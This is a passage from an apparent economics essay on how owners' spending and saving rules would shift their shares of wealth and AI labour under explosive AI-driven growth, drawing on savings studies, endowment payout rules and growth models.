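Owners may change their spending before the boom begins, if they expect wealth to decide who controls AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households who think that AI will replace all human labour at some unknown date. When it does, the AI systems take over the work that people used to do, and households receive control of them according to the capital they hold on that day. For two owners, the ratio of AI labour they control is

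(A/B)^λ

λ measures how strongly the allocation of AI labour depends on wealth. If λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, and if λ = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more. At high values of λ, the allocation approaches winner-takes-all.

Each household now has an extra reason to save, because another dollar of capital also gives it a claim on future AI labour. Maresca calculates the effect using forecasts of when AI will arrive from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. When λ is 1, the one-year interest rate starts at about 10 percent with Cotra's dates and 16 percent with those from Metaculus, compared with 3 percent when λ is 0. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only another one or two percentage points. Households initially save around 80 percent of the economy's output.

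Without the contest, when λ is 0, households instead consume more than the economy produces at first, and they run down their capital for 5 to 12 years. They expect to be richer later whether or not they save, so they consume more now. Expecting a boom can therefore raise or lower consumption, depending on whether owners think their wealth when it begins will determine their place afterwards.

Maresca assumes that all households start with the same wealth and beliefs. They therefore all save the same amount, and their shares of wealth don't change, although their heavy saving changes interest rates a great deal. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every household would be better off if they all saved less, but each has a reason to save more.

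Shares would change if some owners kept spending while others saved. Suppose Anna spends 5 percent of her wealth a year for ten years while Bruno saves everything, so that when AI arrives she has 61 cents for every dollar of his. With λ = 1, she also gets 0.61 units of AI labour for each of his. A higher λ could widen the gap on the day AI arrives, leaving her with 0.37 units for each of his if λ = 2 and 0.14 if λ = 4.

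There are good reasons to discount the size of these effects. Maresca calls the predicted saving rates extreme and expects real households to respond less, since many do not follow AI closely and some cannot borrow. The model holds the total amount of AI labour fixed after AI arrives, so one household can control more only if another controls less. Under explosive growth, owners could build more AI systems, and a latecomer could at least buy some. Maresca also takes AI's arrival date as given, although heavy saving might pay for data centres and bring that date forward.

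The race also ends when AI arrives. The shares of AI labour are then fixed, so the extra reason to save disappears. The model therefore mainly affects the odds at which Anna and Bruno start the boom. Anna's consumption rate during the boom depends again on ordinary preferences.

### Wants that fill up and wants that don't

One way to test a consumption rule is to ask whether Anna could plausibly spend that much on herself. After ten years at a return of 100 percent, she still spends $4 million a year under the fixed-amount rule. She spends about $570 million a year if her spending rises with the square root of her wealth, $16 billion if she spends 40 percent of her income, and $59 billion if she spends 4 percent of her wealth. It is difficult to see how she could spend $59 billion a year on her own comfort, health and music. The test is less useful at a return of 30 percent, because spending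 4 percent of her wealth comes to only $54 million a year after a decade.

If her wants can be satisfied, she probably spends a fixed amount or lets her spending lag far behind her wealth, and a faster boom makes her safer. Trammell and Patel provide some indirect support for a lag. They doubt that the rich save more mainly because necessities take up less of their income, since saving rises with income even among people far above subsistence. That pattern would fit if spending lagged behind wealth at every level.

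However, a planner with high curvature spends a large part of a high return, even though extra spending quickly loses its value to her, as it would for someone whose wants are nearly satisfied. She does this because consumption is her only use for money. If she will have more than enough later, she has little reason to save today, so she might as well spend now, even on things she hardly wants.

The result changes if she also values wealth itself. Caballero's July 2026 revision, *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, drops the power function and works directly with an owner who gets utility from holding wealth as well as from consuming. In an economy that has stopped growing, her consumption is

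c = ρW/(1 + mW)

where m is the strength of her liking for wealth. When W is small, she consumes about ρ times her wealth. As W grows, her consumption levels off at ρ/m, and further wealth adds almost nothing to it. Her wants have filled up, and she saves the rest because she likes having it.

This formula requires a return below her impatience, ρ, so it does not apply to explosive growth. In Caballero's model, an extra dollar of wealth gives her the same utility however rich she is. If the return stayed above ρ, the utility from a saved dollar would grow faster than her impatience discounted it, and she would always gain by postponing her spending. An owner like this would consume next to nothing during a boom. Whether Anna's satisfied wants protect her share therefore depends on whether she cares about something else money can do, such as give her influence or provide for her heirs. If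 she doesn't, she may still leave the surplus invested out of habit, since her AI system can manage it without any effort from her.

Spending for status is different, because how much is enough depends on what other people spend. If Anna wants a house as grand as those of other rich people, and they all spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, she has to spend a similar fraction. Her consumption rate then stays about the same in a boom, and she loses ground to Bruno over decades, whatever the return. If the others spend a larger fraction of their wealth as returns rise, she must too, and the result is closer to spending a fraction of income. The $59 billion that seemed absurd as spending on comfort is less absurd when the goal is to outspend a rival.

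Keeping up is most dangerous when the thing she wants is scarce and wealth like Bruno's sets its price. Suppose Anna spends her $4 million a year on renting the most beautiful beach in the world, and the rent rises in proportion to her and Bruno's combined wealth. As she falls behind, the rent takes a growing fraction of her wealth. Her share of their combined wealth drops to a tenth after 29 years and she is bankrupt after 35, again whatever the return, though she would presumably give up the beach before then.

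Owners can also compete for status by being rich instead of by spending. An owner who wants to top a list of the world's largest fortunes has a strong reason to behave like Bruno. Trammell and Patel point out that their argument does not depend on why some people save more than others, as long as the difference persists. In a boom, owners who seek status could therefore have some of the fastest-growing fortunes if they compete on wealth, or some of the fastest-shrinking shares if they compete on spending.

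## What owners actually spend

The evidence on what rich people and institutions spend comes from times when capital earned ordinary returns. It is a fairly good guide to the growth gap today. For instance, if Anna saves 22 percent of a 6 percent return, she spends 4.7 percent of her wealth a year, and her share of her and Bruno's combined wealth falls from 50 to 10 percent in 47 years.

But the same saving rate can imply very different forecasts for a boom. A planner with a curvature of 1 and an impatience of 4.7 percent would save 22 percent of a 6 percent return, and so would a planner with a curvature of 3 and an impatience of 2 percent. At a 30 percent return, the first would take 47 years to fall to a tenth and the second only 11. Evidence on how spending changes with returns is the most useful for forecasting a boom, but there is much less of it.

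### How much rich households save

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, used a survey that interviewed the same American households in 1983 and 1989. They calculated each household's saving rate by dividing the rise in its wealth, after inflation, by its income over the six years. Among working-age households, the typical rate was 1 percent in the poorest fifth by income, 24 percent in the richest fifth and 51 percent in the richest hundredth. The 51 percent figure rests on only 86 households and has a standard error of 11 points. It dropped to 36 percent when they used consumption to identify households with permanently high incomes. In their simulations, they assume a curvature of 3, in line with earlier studies. If that is right, Anna is closer to the planner who falls to a tenth in 11 years.

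*Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2016) estimates wealth from a century of tax returns. It finds that the richest 1 percent by wealth saved about 20 to 25 percent of their income, the next 9 percent about 15 percent, and everyone else about 3 percent. These rates exclude changes in asset prices but include the profits that people's companies retain.

Saez and Zucman could not follow individual families, so they compared the richest group in one year with the richest group in the next, even though some members had changed. Van Langenhove (2025), in *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, argues that this makes saving look too low. He follows the same households over time and finds that the richest tenth saved 53 percent of everything they received, including capital gains and inheritances. However, he measures the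 past saving of households that are rich at the end of each period, and some of them are rich because they had just done unusually well. A forecast for Anna should start with people who are already rich and follow them forwards, so 53 percent is probably too high for her.

Averages also hide the differences between owners that matter most here. Bach, Calvet and Sodini find that in Sweden, the yearly rate of saving from income has a standard deviation of close to 60 percent among people with positive wealth. Much of that spread must come from people with small savings, who can double them with a few months' pay. Still, the richest 1 percent surely include some people like Anna and some like Bruno, and we can't tell from an average how far apart they are.

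American households outside the richest tenth have lost share partly because they saved little. They owned 35 percent of the country's wealth in the mid-1980s and 23 percent in 2012, so the ratio of their wealth to the richest tenth's fell by about 2.2 percent a year. At that rate, a group's share would take about a century to fall from 50 to 10 percent. Saez and Zucman calculate that if these households had saved 3 percent of their income throughout, they would have kept 30 percent of the wealth. Low saving therefore accounts for more than half of the fall in the ratio. These households lost share even though they earned most of the country's wages, which owners under full automation could not count on.

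### Gains that owners leave alone

Rich people's wealth grows mostly because what they own rises in value, and they seem to spend very little of these gains. Norway taxes wealth, so its tax authority has records of what every household owns. In *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019) used these records for 2005 to 2015, along with records of share ownership and house sales, to separate two kinds of saving. Net saving is what a household sets aside from wages, dividends and other income. Gross saving also includes the rise in value of what it already owns.

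The typical net saving rate was about 7 percent at nearly every level of wealth, except among the poorest households. The gross rate rose from around zero for households with no wealth to 35 percent for the richest 1 percent. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding", because people keep assets that have gained value instead of selling them to pay for consumption. The pattern also extends beyond housing. Among households with a good part of their financial wealth in shares, gross saving in financial assets rose from about 2 percent at the bottom to between 20 and 30 percent at the top.

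The difference between the two kinds of saving matters much more when returns are high. Norwegian stocks returned about 6 percent a year over the long run, with 3.25 points from rising prices and about 2.8 from dividends. Suppose Anna owns only stocks, spends 93 percent of her dividends and keeps all her capital gains invested. She spends 2.6 percent of her wealth a year, and her share falls to a tenth of its starting level in 85 years.

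Suppose the return rises to 30 percent. If companies pay out the same proportion of their returns as before, her dividends rise to 14 percent of her wealth and the fall takes 17 years. If dividends stay at 2.8 percent of her wealth and companies reinvest the rest, the fall still takes 85 years. A company that can earn 30 percent on new machines has a strong reason to reinvest, so the longer estimate is plausible for an owner who spends only her dividends.

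The table converts the household figures into growth gaps. It assumes the owner has no wages and treats everything she doesn't save as consumption. This makes the gap somewhat too wide in the rows based on income before tax, since Bruno would pay taxes too. The conversions in this section are original calculations.

| Evidence | Growth gap at a 6 percent return | Fall from 50 to 10 percent | The same fall at a 30 percent return, if she spends the same fraction of her income |
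|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent by income, Dynan and colleagues | 2.9 percent | 75 years | 15 years |
| Richest 1 percent by wealth, Saez and Zucman | 4.5 to 4.8 percent | 46 to 49 years | 9 to 10 years |
| Richest 10 percent by wealth, Van Langenhove | 2.8 percent | 78 years | 16 years |
| Shareholder who spends 93 percent of dividends, based on Fagereng and colleagues | 2.6 percent | 85 years | 17 years |

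Owners might not go on ignoring their gains in a boom. In standard theory, they should save a temporary gain but spend part of a lasting one. Fagereng and colleagues offer two main explanations for why Norwegians ignored their gains. Selling an asset can be costly, especially if it is the house you live in. Prices may also have risen because people became keener to hold assets, which would make owners less willing to sell. Neither explanation fits a boom well. An AI system could sell a small part of Anna's portfolio every morning at almost no cost, and the gains would come from machines producing more.

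Tax is a better reason to expect owners to keep leaving their gains unspent. As long as governments tax gains only on sale, an owner who sells assets to spend the gains owes tax on them. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025), in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, estimate that 45 percent of American capital gains go to the richest 1 percent. The effective tax rate on gains is only 5 percent, because owners sell so little. In Van Langenhove's data, more than 80 percent of saving by the richest tenth is passive, nearly all of it capital gains.

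Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, disagree that capital gains alone explain why the rich save more. They compare the wealth of Americans aged 48 to 62, including pensions, with their lifetime earnings from work. The top 2 percent by lifetime earnings have wealth equal to 1.01 times those earnings. Without unrealised gains (increases in the value of unsold assets), the figure is 0.71, still more than three times the figure for the bottom 60 percent. So high earners do seem to save more of their pay. Llanes and colleagues think the Norwegian result differs partly because a ranking by wealth includes many retired people and young heirs, who save less from income.

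This may count in favour of using the Norwegian figures to predict behaviour after full automation. Nearly every owner would then live on capital, as retired people and heirs do, with no salary to save from.

### What institutions pay out

Universities, foundations and sovereign funds can last for centuries, and many of them follow written spending rules. The 657 American colleges, universities and related foundations in the yearly NACUBO-Commonfund survey spent 4.9 percent of their endowments on average in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.8 percent the year before. At that rate, an endowment's share of wealth falls from 50 to 10 percent in 45 years if the other owner earns the same return and reinvests all of it. The surveyed endowments' average annual return over ten years was 7.7 percent, so they spent about two thirds of what they earned.

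The largest endowments probably spend less than the average. Institutions withdrew a total of $33.4 billion, or about 3.8 percent of the $878 billion in endowments recorded a year earlier. That rate would lengthen the fall to 58 years. Donors also gave the institutions $14 billion. If gifts kept offsetting withdrawals to the same extent, the gap would be only 2.2 percent and the fall would take a century, but donors' own fortunes would have to keep up with the boom.

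Most of these institutions would spend a smaller percentage if their wealth grew quickly. According to Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026), a survey of 270 American non-profits, three quarters set their spending as a percentage of the endowment's market value. The most common target is 5 percent, and about half of those that describe their averaging method use the average value over the past 12 quarters. When an endowment grows fast, this average falls far behind its current value. At a steady growth rate g, the average over the past three years is

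(1 − e^(−3g))/(3g)

times the current value. With a return of 30 percent, a 5 percent rule therefore pays out only about 3.4 percent of current wealth, and the fall to a tenth takes 64 years. With a return of 100 percent, the payout is 1.6 percent and the fall takes 137 years.

This happened on a small scale in 2022. Among 64 institutions with ten years of data, the mean payout fell from 4.9 percent of wealth in 2021 to 3.9 percent in 2022, which implies that their portfolios had outgrown their spending by roughly a quarter in one year. By 2025 the payout was back at 5 percent. In a long boom, it would stay low until the boom ended if boards did not change their spending rules.

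Another 7 percent of the institutions raise spending each year by inflation or a fixed percentage, whatever their investments earn. In a boom, that would protect them from losing ground almost as well as spending a fixed amount. But all 17 that describe their rule in detail also set a minimum, between 3 and 4.5 percent of the endowment's value. Spending would soon fall to that minimum, and the growth gap would return to about the same percentage.

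Boards might also change the percentage they spend. NACUBO-Commonfund describes the usual return target as inflation plus 5 percent, which lets a university spend 5 percent a year and keep the endowment's purchasing power. Norway's fiscal rule for its oil fund follows the same principle. The government may spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, averaged over good and bad times, because that is the fund's expected real return. If the figure stayed at 3 percent, the fund's share would fall to a tenth of its starting level in 73 years. But Norway lowered the figure from 4 percent in 2017 because it had lowered its estimate of the return. If the estimate rose to 30 percent and the government followed the same principle, it would spend 30 percent of the fund a year, and the fund's share would fall to a tenth in about seven years.

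American non-profits seem slower to adjust. Cambridge Associates found that two thirds of those with a percentage spending target kept the same one from 2020 to 2025. That may only be because expected returns didn't change enough to force a decision. A university whose endowment grew 25 percent a year would face loud demands from students and others to spend more of it.

An American foundation that spends the legal minimum of 5 percent a year takes 44 years to shrink to a tenth of its starting size relative to an owner who reinvests everything. In a boom, its trustees could choose to spend far more, and the foundation would still grow in absolute terms.

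### How large fortunes come apart

Fortunes also shrink in steps, when owners die or give money away. Suppose Anna's family divides its wealth equally between two heirs every 30 years, and the heirs marry people with little money. The ratio of each heir's wealth to that of an owner who never divides anything then halves every generation. That is equivalent to a growth gap of 2.3 percent a year, which takes about 95 years to bring a share down from 50 to 10 percent. With three heirs, it takes 60 years. Although cousins may give their AI systems conflicting instructions, if we count the whole family as one principal, division doesn't reduce its share.

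Gifts also move wealth without using it up. If Anna gives half her fortune to a foundation, her odds halve at once, but the foundation becomes a principal too. It could outgrow her if it spends a smaller percentage of its wealth than she does of hers.

Faster growth does not by itself make people die sooner or have more children, so these losses do not come faster when returns are higher. At 30 percent a year, an unspent fortune grows about 8,000-fold in the 30 years between one inheritance and the next, and growth may well stop before a second one. Trammell and Patel expect that parents might hand over wealth earlier, since children without wages would otherwise wait most of their lives for it. Longer lives would delay the transfer. Trammell and Patel also cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived as long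 as they planned to. Some saving by old people is therefore accidental, and owners who could predict their lifespans better might spend more.

Changes in the largest American fortunes have mostly had causes other than spending. Between 1929 and 1980, the average real wealth of the richest 0.01 percent of families halved. Saez and Zucman think the most likely cause was the New Deal, which brought progressive taxes on income and estates and tighter limits on finance. Spending did matter in the 1930s, when companies with little or no profit kept paying dividends and the richest 1 percent ran down their capital.

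The same top group's share of wealth then rose from 2.2 percent in 1978 to 11.2 percent in 2012, a growth gap of about 5 percent a year between the group and everyone else. An alternative estimate that allows for higher interest rates on large fortunes gives 4.4 percent. The gap is about as wide as the one between Anna and Bruno when she spends 5 percent of her wealth, so a gap that wide is not outlandish. But new families entered the group, and Saez and Zucman find that rising income was the main reason the share of the richest 1 percent as a whole grew. We therefore can't treat the 5 percent as the result of saving more.

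Individual fortunes are less stable than these averages suggest. Van Langenhove finds that nearly 30 percent of the wealthiest households have negative total saving in a given period. That figure excludes households that lost so much they dropped out of the group. Bad luck with investments probably explains many of these losses.

### Requiring people to spend

Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, which could apply every year, or over a lifetime through a cap on inheritances. If the government confiscated whatever an owner failed to spend, the rule would work like a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. They admit this is a clumsy way to tax, but it is simple, and politicians would not have to call it a tax. They also consider a maximum spending rate for people at the bottom, who might otherwise use up the capital they and their descendants would need to live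 on.

The effect of a 5 percent spending minimum would depend on how much other people spend. If Anna would otherwise spend 4 or 5 percent of her wealth, the minimum would stop her decline, because Bruno would have to spend as much as she does. If she spends 40 percent of her income, the minimum helps her much less. At a return of 30 percent, she spends 12 percent of her wealth, so the gap between her spending rate and Bruno's narrows from 12 to 7 points, and she takes 31 years to fall to a tenth instead of 18. At a return of 100 percent, she takes 6.3 years instead of 5.5. In that case the minimum for individuals would be close to meaningless, as Trammell and Patel say of the minimum for foundations.

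A spending minimum set as a fraction of income would not have this weakness. If Anna and Bruno both had to spend at least 40 percent of their returns, and Anna chose to spend no more than that, their shares would stay equal at any return. But both fortunes would grow at only 60 percent of the return. Trammell and Patel warn that the loss of growth would be larger than it is today, because lower saving permanently slows an economy that grows by accumulating capital.

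## How fast the economy could grow and what capital would earn

Today, a country that keeps building factories soon runs out of people to staff them, but under full automation it could also build machines to do that work. Some of this year's output would go into robots, computer chips, power stations and the factories that make them, and next year these would produce more of everything, including more robots. Trammell and Patel describe this as a world of self-replicating robot factories, although no single factory has to copy itself as long as the whole supply chain can. They add that each improvement in technology could then raise the growth rate permanently, because capital would reproduce faster. Rich countries have instead grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries, which is one reason Trammell and Patel think labour has been a bottleneck.

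Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if the machines invent nothing, and that automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

The simplest model of this feedback is

Y = A × K

where Y is yearly output, K is capital and A is what a unit of capital produces in a year. If a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, owners earn a return of r = A − δ. If owners as a group save a fraction s of that income, capital grows by s × r a year. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate:

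g = s × r

Suppose $100 of machines produce $40 of output a year, and $10 of that replaces worn-out machines. The return is 30 percent. If owners save two thirds of their income, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. It can grow at 30 percent only if nobody consumes anything.

### The payout that keeps a share constant

Anna's share of the world's wealth stays constant if her fortune grows as fast as everyone's wealth combined. Her fortune grows at r − c, where c is her consumption rate, and the world's wealth grows at g. She therefore holds her place if

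c = r − g

With a return of 30 percent and growth of 20 percent, Anna can consume 10 percent of her wealth a year without her share of world wealth falling. Since g = s × r, 10 percent is also owners' average consumption rate, weighted by wealth. If Anna consumes 5 percent, her share rises, even though she loses ground to Bruno.

To keep her share of total wealth, an owner must consume a smaller percentage of her own wealth as reinvestors like Bruno come to own more. Suppose the reinvestors start with half of all wealth and the other owners consume 20 percent of theirs each year, so average consumption is 10 percent of wealth. After 11 years the reinvestors own 90 percent, average consumption is down to 2 percent, and the economy is growing at 28 percent a year. After 23 years they own 99 percent, and an owner who wants to keep her share can consume only 0.2 percent of her wealth each year.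 If she still consumes 10 percent, her share falls by almost a tenth every year.

Anna could follow the payout down without ever cutting her spending in dollars. If she starts with $100 million, she can spend at a rate of $10 million a year at first and $100 million a year after 23 years, because by then she has about $50 billion. Her spending grows by 10 percent a year throughout. She would still end up with only half as much for every dollar of Bruno's as she had at the start, since her share of the world's wealth has stayed the same while his has doubled. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.)

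### How fast machines could multiply

*GATE*, a simulation that the research group Epoch AI released in March 2025, models an economy in which investors buy chips and pay for research that improves chips and software. More computing power lets AI do more of the tasks that people now do, which raises output, and part of the extra output buys more chips. The simulated economy grows at 2 to 20 times the usual 3 percent a year while automation is under way.

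In the simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), with the default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI has automated between 50 and 70 percent. In a more pessimistic version, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their work, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. Growth is still 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, and it becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

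These figures are better evidence of how growth could speed up than of when it would. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and the optimal investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. The simulation assumes that AI can replace people in physical work without robots, which makes growth too fast, but it also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth. GATE does not model interest rates, according to its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), so we can't use it to estimate what Anna and Bruno would earn.

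Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from steel, machinery and electricity instead. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. A series of longer posts sets out the method. Let x be the list of what each industry produces. Some of this output goes to other industries as inputs (Zx), some replaces worn-out capital (Dx), and the rest can become new capital. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

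x = Zx + Dx + gBx

where B records how much capital each industry needs per dollar of output. Binder solves this for 398 industries to find the highest possible g. With only one industry, the equation reduces to

g = (1 − z − d) / b

which is what remains of a dollar of output after paying for inputs and wear, divided by the capital it took to produce. That is the return r in the simpler model. Binder's maximum growth rate can therefore serve as a rough estimate of what capital would earn before tax.

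The table gives the main results from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, followed by one from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. All are continuous rates. "Emergency" means factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, emergency running, no consumption | 59 percent | 1.2 years |
| 2017 methods, every plant running all week, no consumption | 95 percent | 9 months |
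| 2017 methods, emergency running, with consumption | 32 percent | 2.2 years |
| 2017 methods, every plant running all week, with consumption | 57 percent | 1.2 years |
| Methods chosen again to suit cheap robot labour, no consumption | 100 to 200 percent | 4 to 8 months |

The first four rows allow for costlier mining and for construction delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Six months is fast but has precedent, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The last row uses only present or past methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which makes it the better design when robots are cheap.

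A single robot could pay for itself much faster than these rates suggest. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour produces about $260,000 a year, so it recovers its cost in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think the robot population could double within months even if robots' own earnings paid for all the new ones. They point out that fruit flies copy themselves far faster than factories do, but they don't forecast that industry would match the flies, partly because factories need planning permission.

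The six-week figure can't last, because the price of robot labour would fall as robots multiplied. The robots would also need mines, power stations and machine tools, which take much longer to pay for themselves. Binder's rates include all of these, so they are a better guide to what a large, diversified fortune would earn. They also depend little on the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories running as they do today.

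Binder's figures imply that an owner could at first consume 27 percent of her wealth a year and keep her share, because with emergency running the return is about 59 percent and growth with consumption is 32 percent. If every plant ran all week, she could consume 38 percent. Both figures depend on how much other people spend, which Binder takes from the same kind of optimal plan as in the earlier discussion of curvature. He cites estimates of curvature between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. At that curvature, with an impatience of 2 percent and a return of 59 percent, Anna would choose to consume 17 percent of her wealth a year. Her share of her and Bruno's combined wealth would fall from 50 to 10 percent in 13 years.

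The economy could not reach these growth rates immediately, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates the fastest way to shift production without lowering anyone's living standards. If owners save half of output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3, which means average growth of 16 percent a year and then 30 percent. Saving more than about 70 percent hardly speeds this up, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

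A small group of owners like Bruno could start the process, even if nobody else saved more. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors put 13 percent of GDP a year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it produces, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent a year, output still doubles in about twelve years.

Growth could also keep accelerating. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data as well as capital, and A rises with output instead of staying fixed. Output then becomes infinite by a definite date. This is physically impossible, but it suggests that assuming a constant return may underestimate what capital would earn during part of the boom.

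### Growth so far

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and, by the government's first estimate, 3.4 percent in the third. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, by the same estimate, business investment grew at a 12.7 percent rate and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent.

Even so, the boom has added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates, with a model that the Federal Reserve uses, that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the stock market boom that came with it, he puts the total at about 0.6 percent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) similarly finds that AI investment and AI-related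 imports roughly cancelled out in third-quarter growth. The effect on world output is presumably larger, since the chips America imports count as output in the countries that make them.

Furman left productivity gains out of his estimate. He thinks they have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

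Production of a few kinds of machines is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, and that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. But manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and a shortage of precision gears currently limits them to roughly 500,000 a year.

These data count against GATE's default dates. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, because people still staff nearly all the factories, mines and building sites. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing all human work, and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job. Coefficient Giving's earlier report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out an acceleration, because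 growth had sped up before.

### Whether returns would stay high

Albrecht objects to the assumption that A stays the same however much capital there is. If each additional machine adds less value than the last, the return eventually falls to the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers demand, and accumulation stops. For capital to grow without limit, the return has to stay above that level forever.

Depreciation makes the test harder to pass. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 5 percent a year to wear and another 20 to 30 percent to obsolescence. The rapid progress that lets machines replace people would also make older machines lose value quickly. With total depreciation of 30 percent and impatience of 3 percent, capital would have to produce more than 33 percent of its value every year to pass. In the earlier example, $100 of machines produced $40. If depreciation were 30 percent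 instead of 10, the return would fall from 30 percent to 10.

This is a serious problem for someone who owns only AI chips, but a smaller one for someone who owns every kind of capital. Binder's rates are already net of measured depreciation, much of which is obsolescence, and chips make up only a small part of the capital in his automated economy. Mines and power stations don't go out of date each year. Even if every kind of capital lost a further 25 percent a year, the returns in the first two rows of the table would still be 34 and 70 percent. Short-lived capital can also be a sensible choice, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. It is better to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner.

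Land is harder to dismiss because nobody can make more of it. If land and other fixed resources receive a constant share β of income, the yearly output from an extra unit of capital falls in proportion to K^(−β) as the capital stock K grows. Suppose again that machines initially produce 40 percent of their value a year and lose 10 percent. If β is a tenth, the return falls from 30 percent to 22 percent when capital has grown tenfold and to 10 percent when it has grown a thousandfold. It reaches Albrecht's 3 percent only when capital has grown about 76,000-fold. But if β is three tenths, the return reaches 3 percent when capital has grown only 42-fold.

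The disagreement about returns is therefore largely about how much fixed resources will matter. Binder finds that mining is only about 1 percent of output and that worse ores would slow growth very little. Oil would run short once the economy had grown about fourfold, and switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time towards two years. This suggests that β would be small at first, but it could rise later if land for solar panels and factories became scarce. The supply of energy would also eventually limit growth.

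Bruno also doesn't need Albrecht's "forever" to outgrow Anna. If Anna spends 40 percent of her income, her share of their combined wealth falls to a tenth by the time Bruno's fortune has grown about 240-fold. If all capital had grown that much, returns would still be above 10 percent with β at a tenth, but with β at three tenths, ordinary savers would have stopped accumulating long before then.

Tasks that machines can't do could slow growth in much the same way. Economists call them bottlenecks or weak links, because even plentiful output from every other task is of little use without them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would slow a growth explosion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with two tasks, in which machines take over the mental one after about 11.5 years and the physical one after 92.

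The long wait in that example depends partly on the assumption that computing power grows by 20 percent a year. At a continuous 100 percent, the wait for the physical task would be 18 years. The example also assumes that an hour of physical work needs about 280 times as much computing as the central estimate Binder uses for a whole human brain, although he notes that plausible values span a factor of 10,000. Binder's reply to the bottleneck argument is that people who lose their jobs elsewhere can do whatever machines can't. If people were still needed for one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works only if displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks, and Potlogea and Ho's more pessimistic simulation assumes they can't.

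Other forecasts are more moderate. The research organisation RAND compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world, and 2.6 points higher in the median simulation. Added to ordinary growth, that would usually be below 10 percent a year.

Returns could also fall for lack of customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts. The workers have no wages to spend and the ten owners have eaten their fill, so most of the machines stand idle. In his numerical example, output would have to fall unless investment rose from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent, a rise he considers unrealistic without many more profitable things to build. But explosive growth would need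 investment on about that scale, and owners like Bruno would spend their income on machines instead of consumption. Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink, partly because people keep finding new things to want.

### What a falling return does to each side

A falling return slows the growth of both fortunes, but its effect on the gap between them depends on Anna's spending rule. The table shows how fast each fortune grows.

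| Return | Bruno, who reinvests everything | Anna, spending 5 percent of her wealth | Anna, spending 40 percent of her income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30 percent | 25 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 0 | 3 percent |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | −3 percent | 1.2 percent |

If Anna spends a fraction of her income, she loses share quickly during the boom and slowly afterwards. If she spends 5 percent of her wealth each year, she loses share at a constant rate, but her wealth shrinks once the return drops below 5 percent. Spending a fixed $4 million a year is the safest rule if the boom comes first. After ten years at a 30 percent return, she would have about $1.75 billion, and any return above 0.25 percent would cover her spending.

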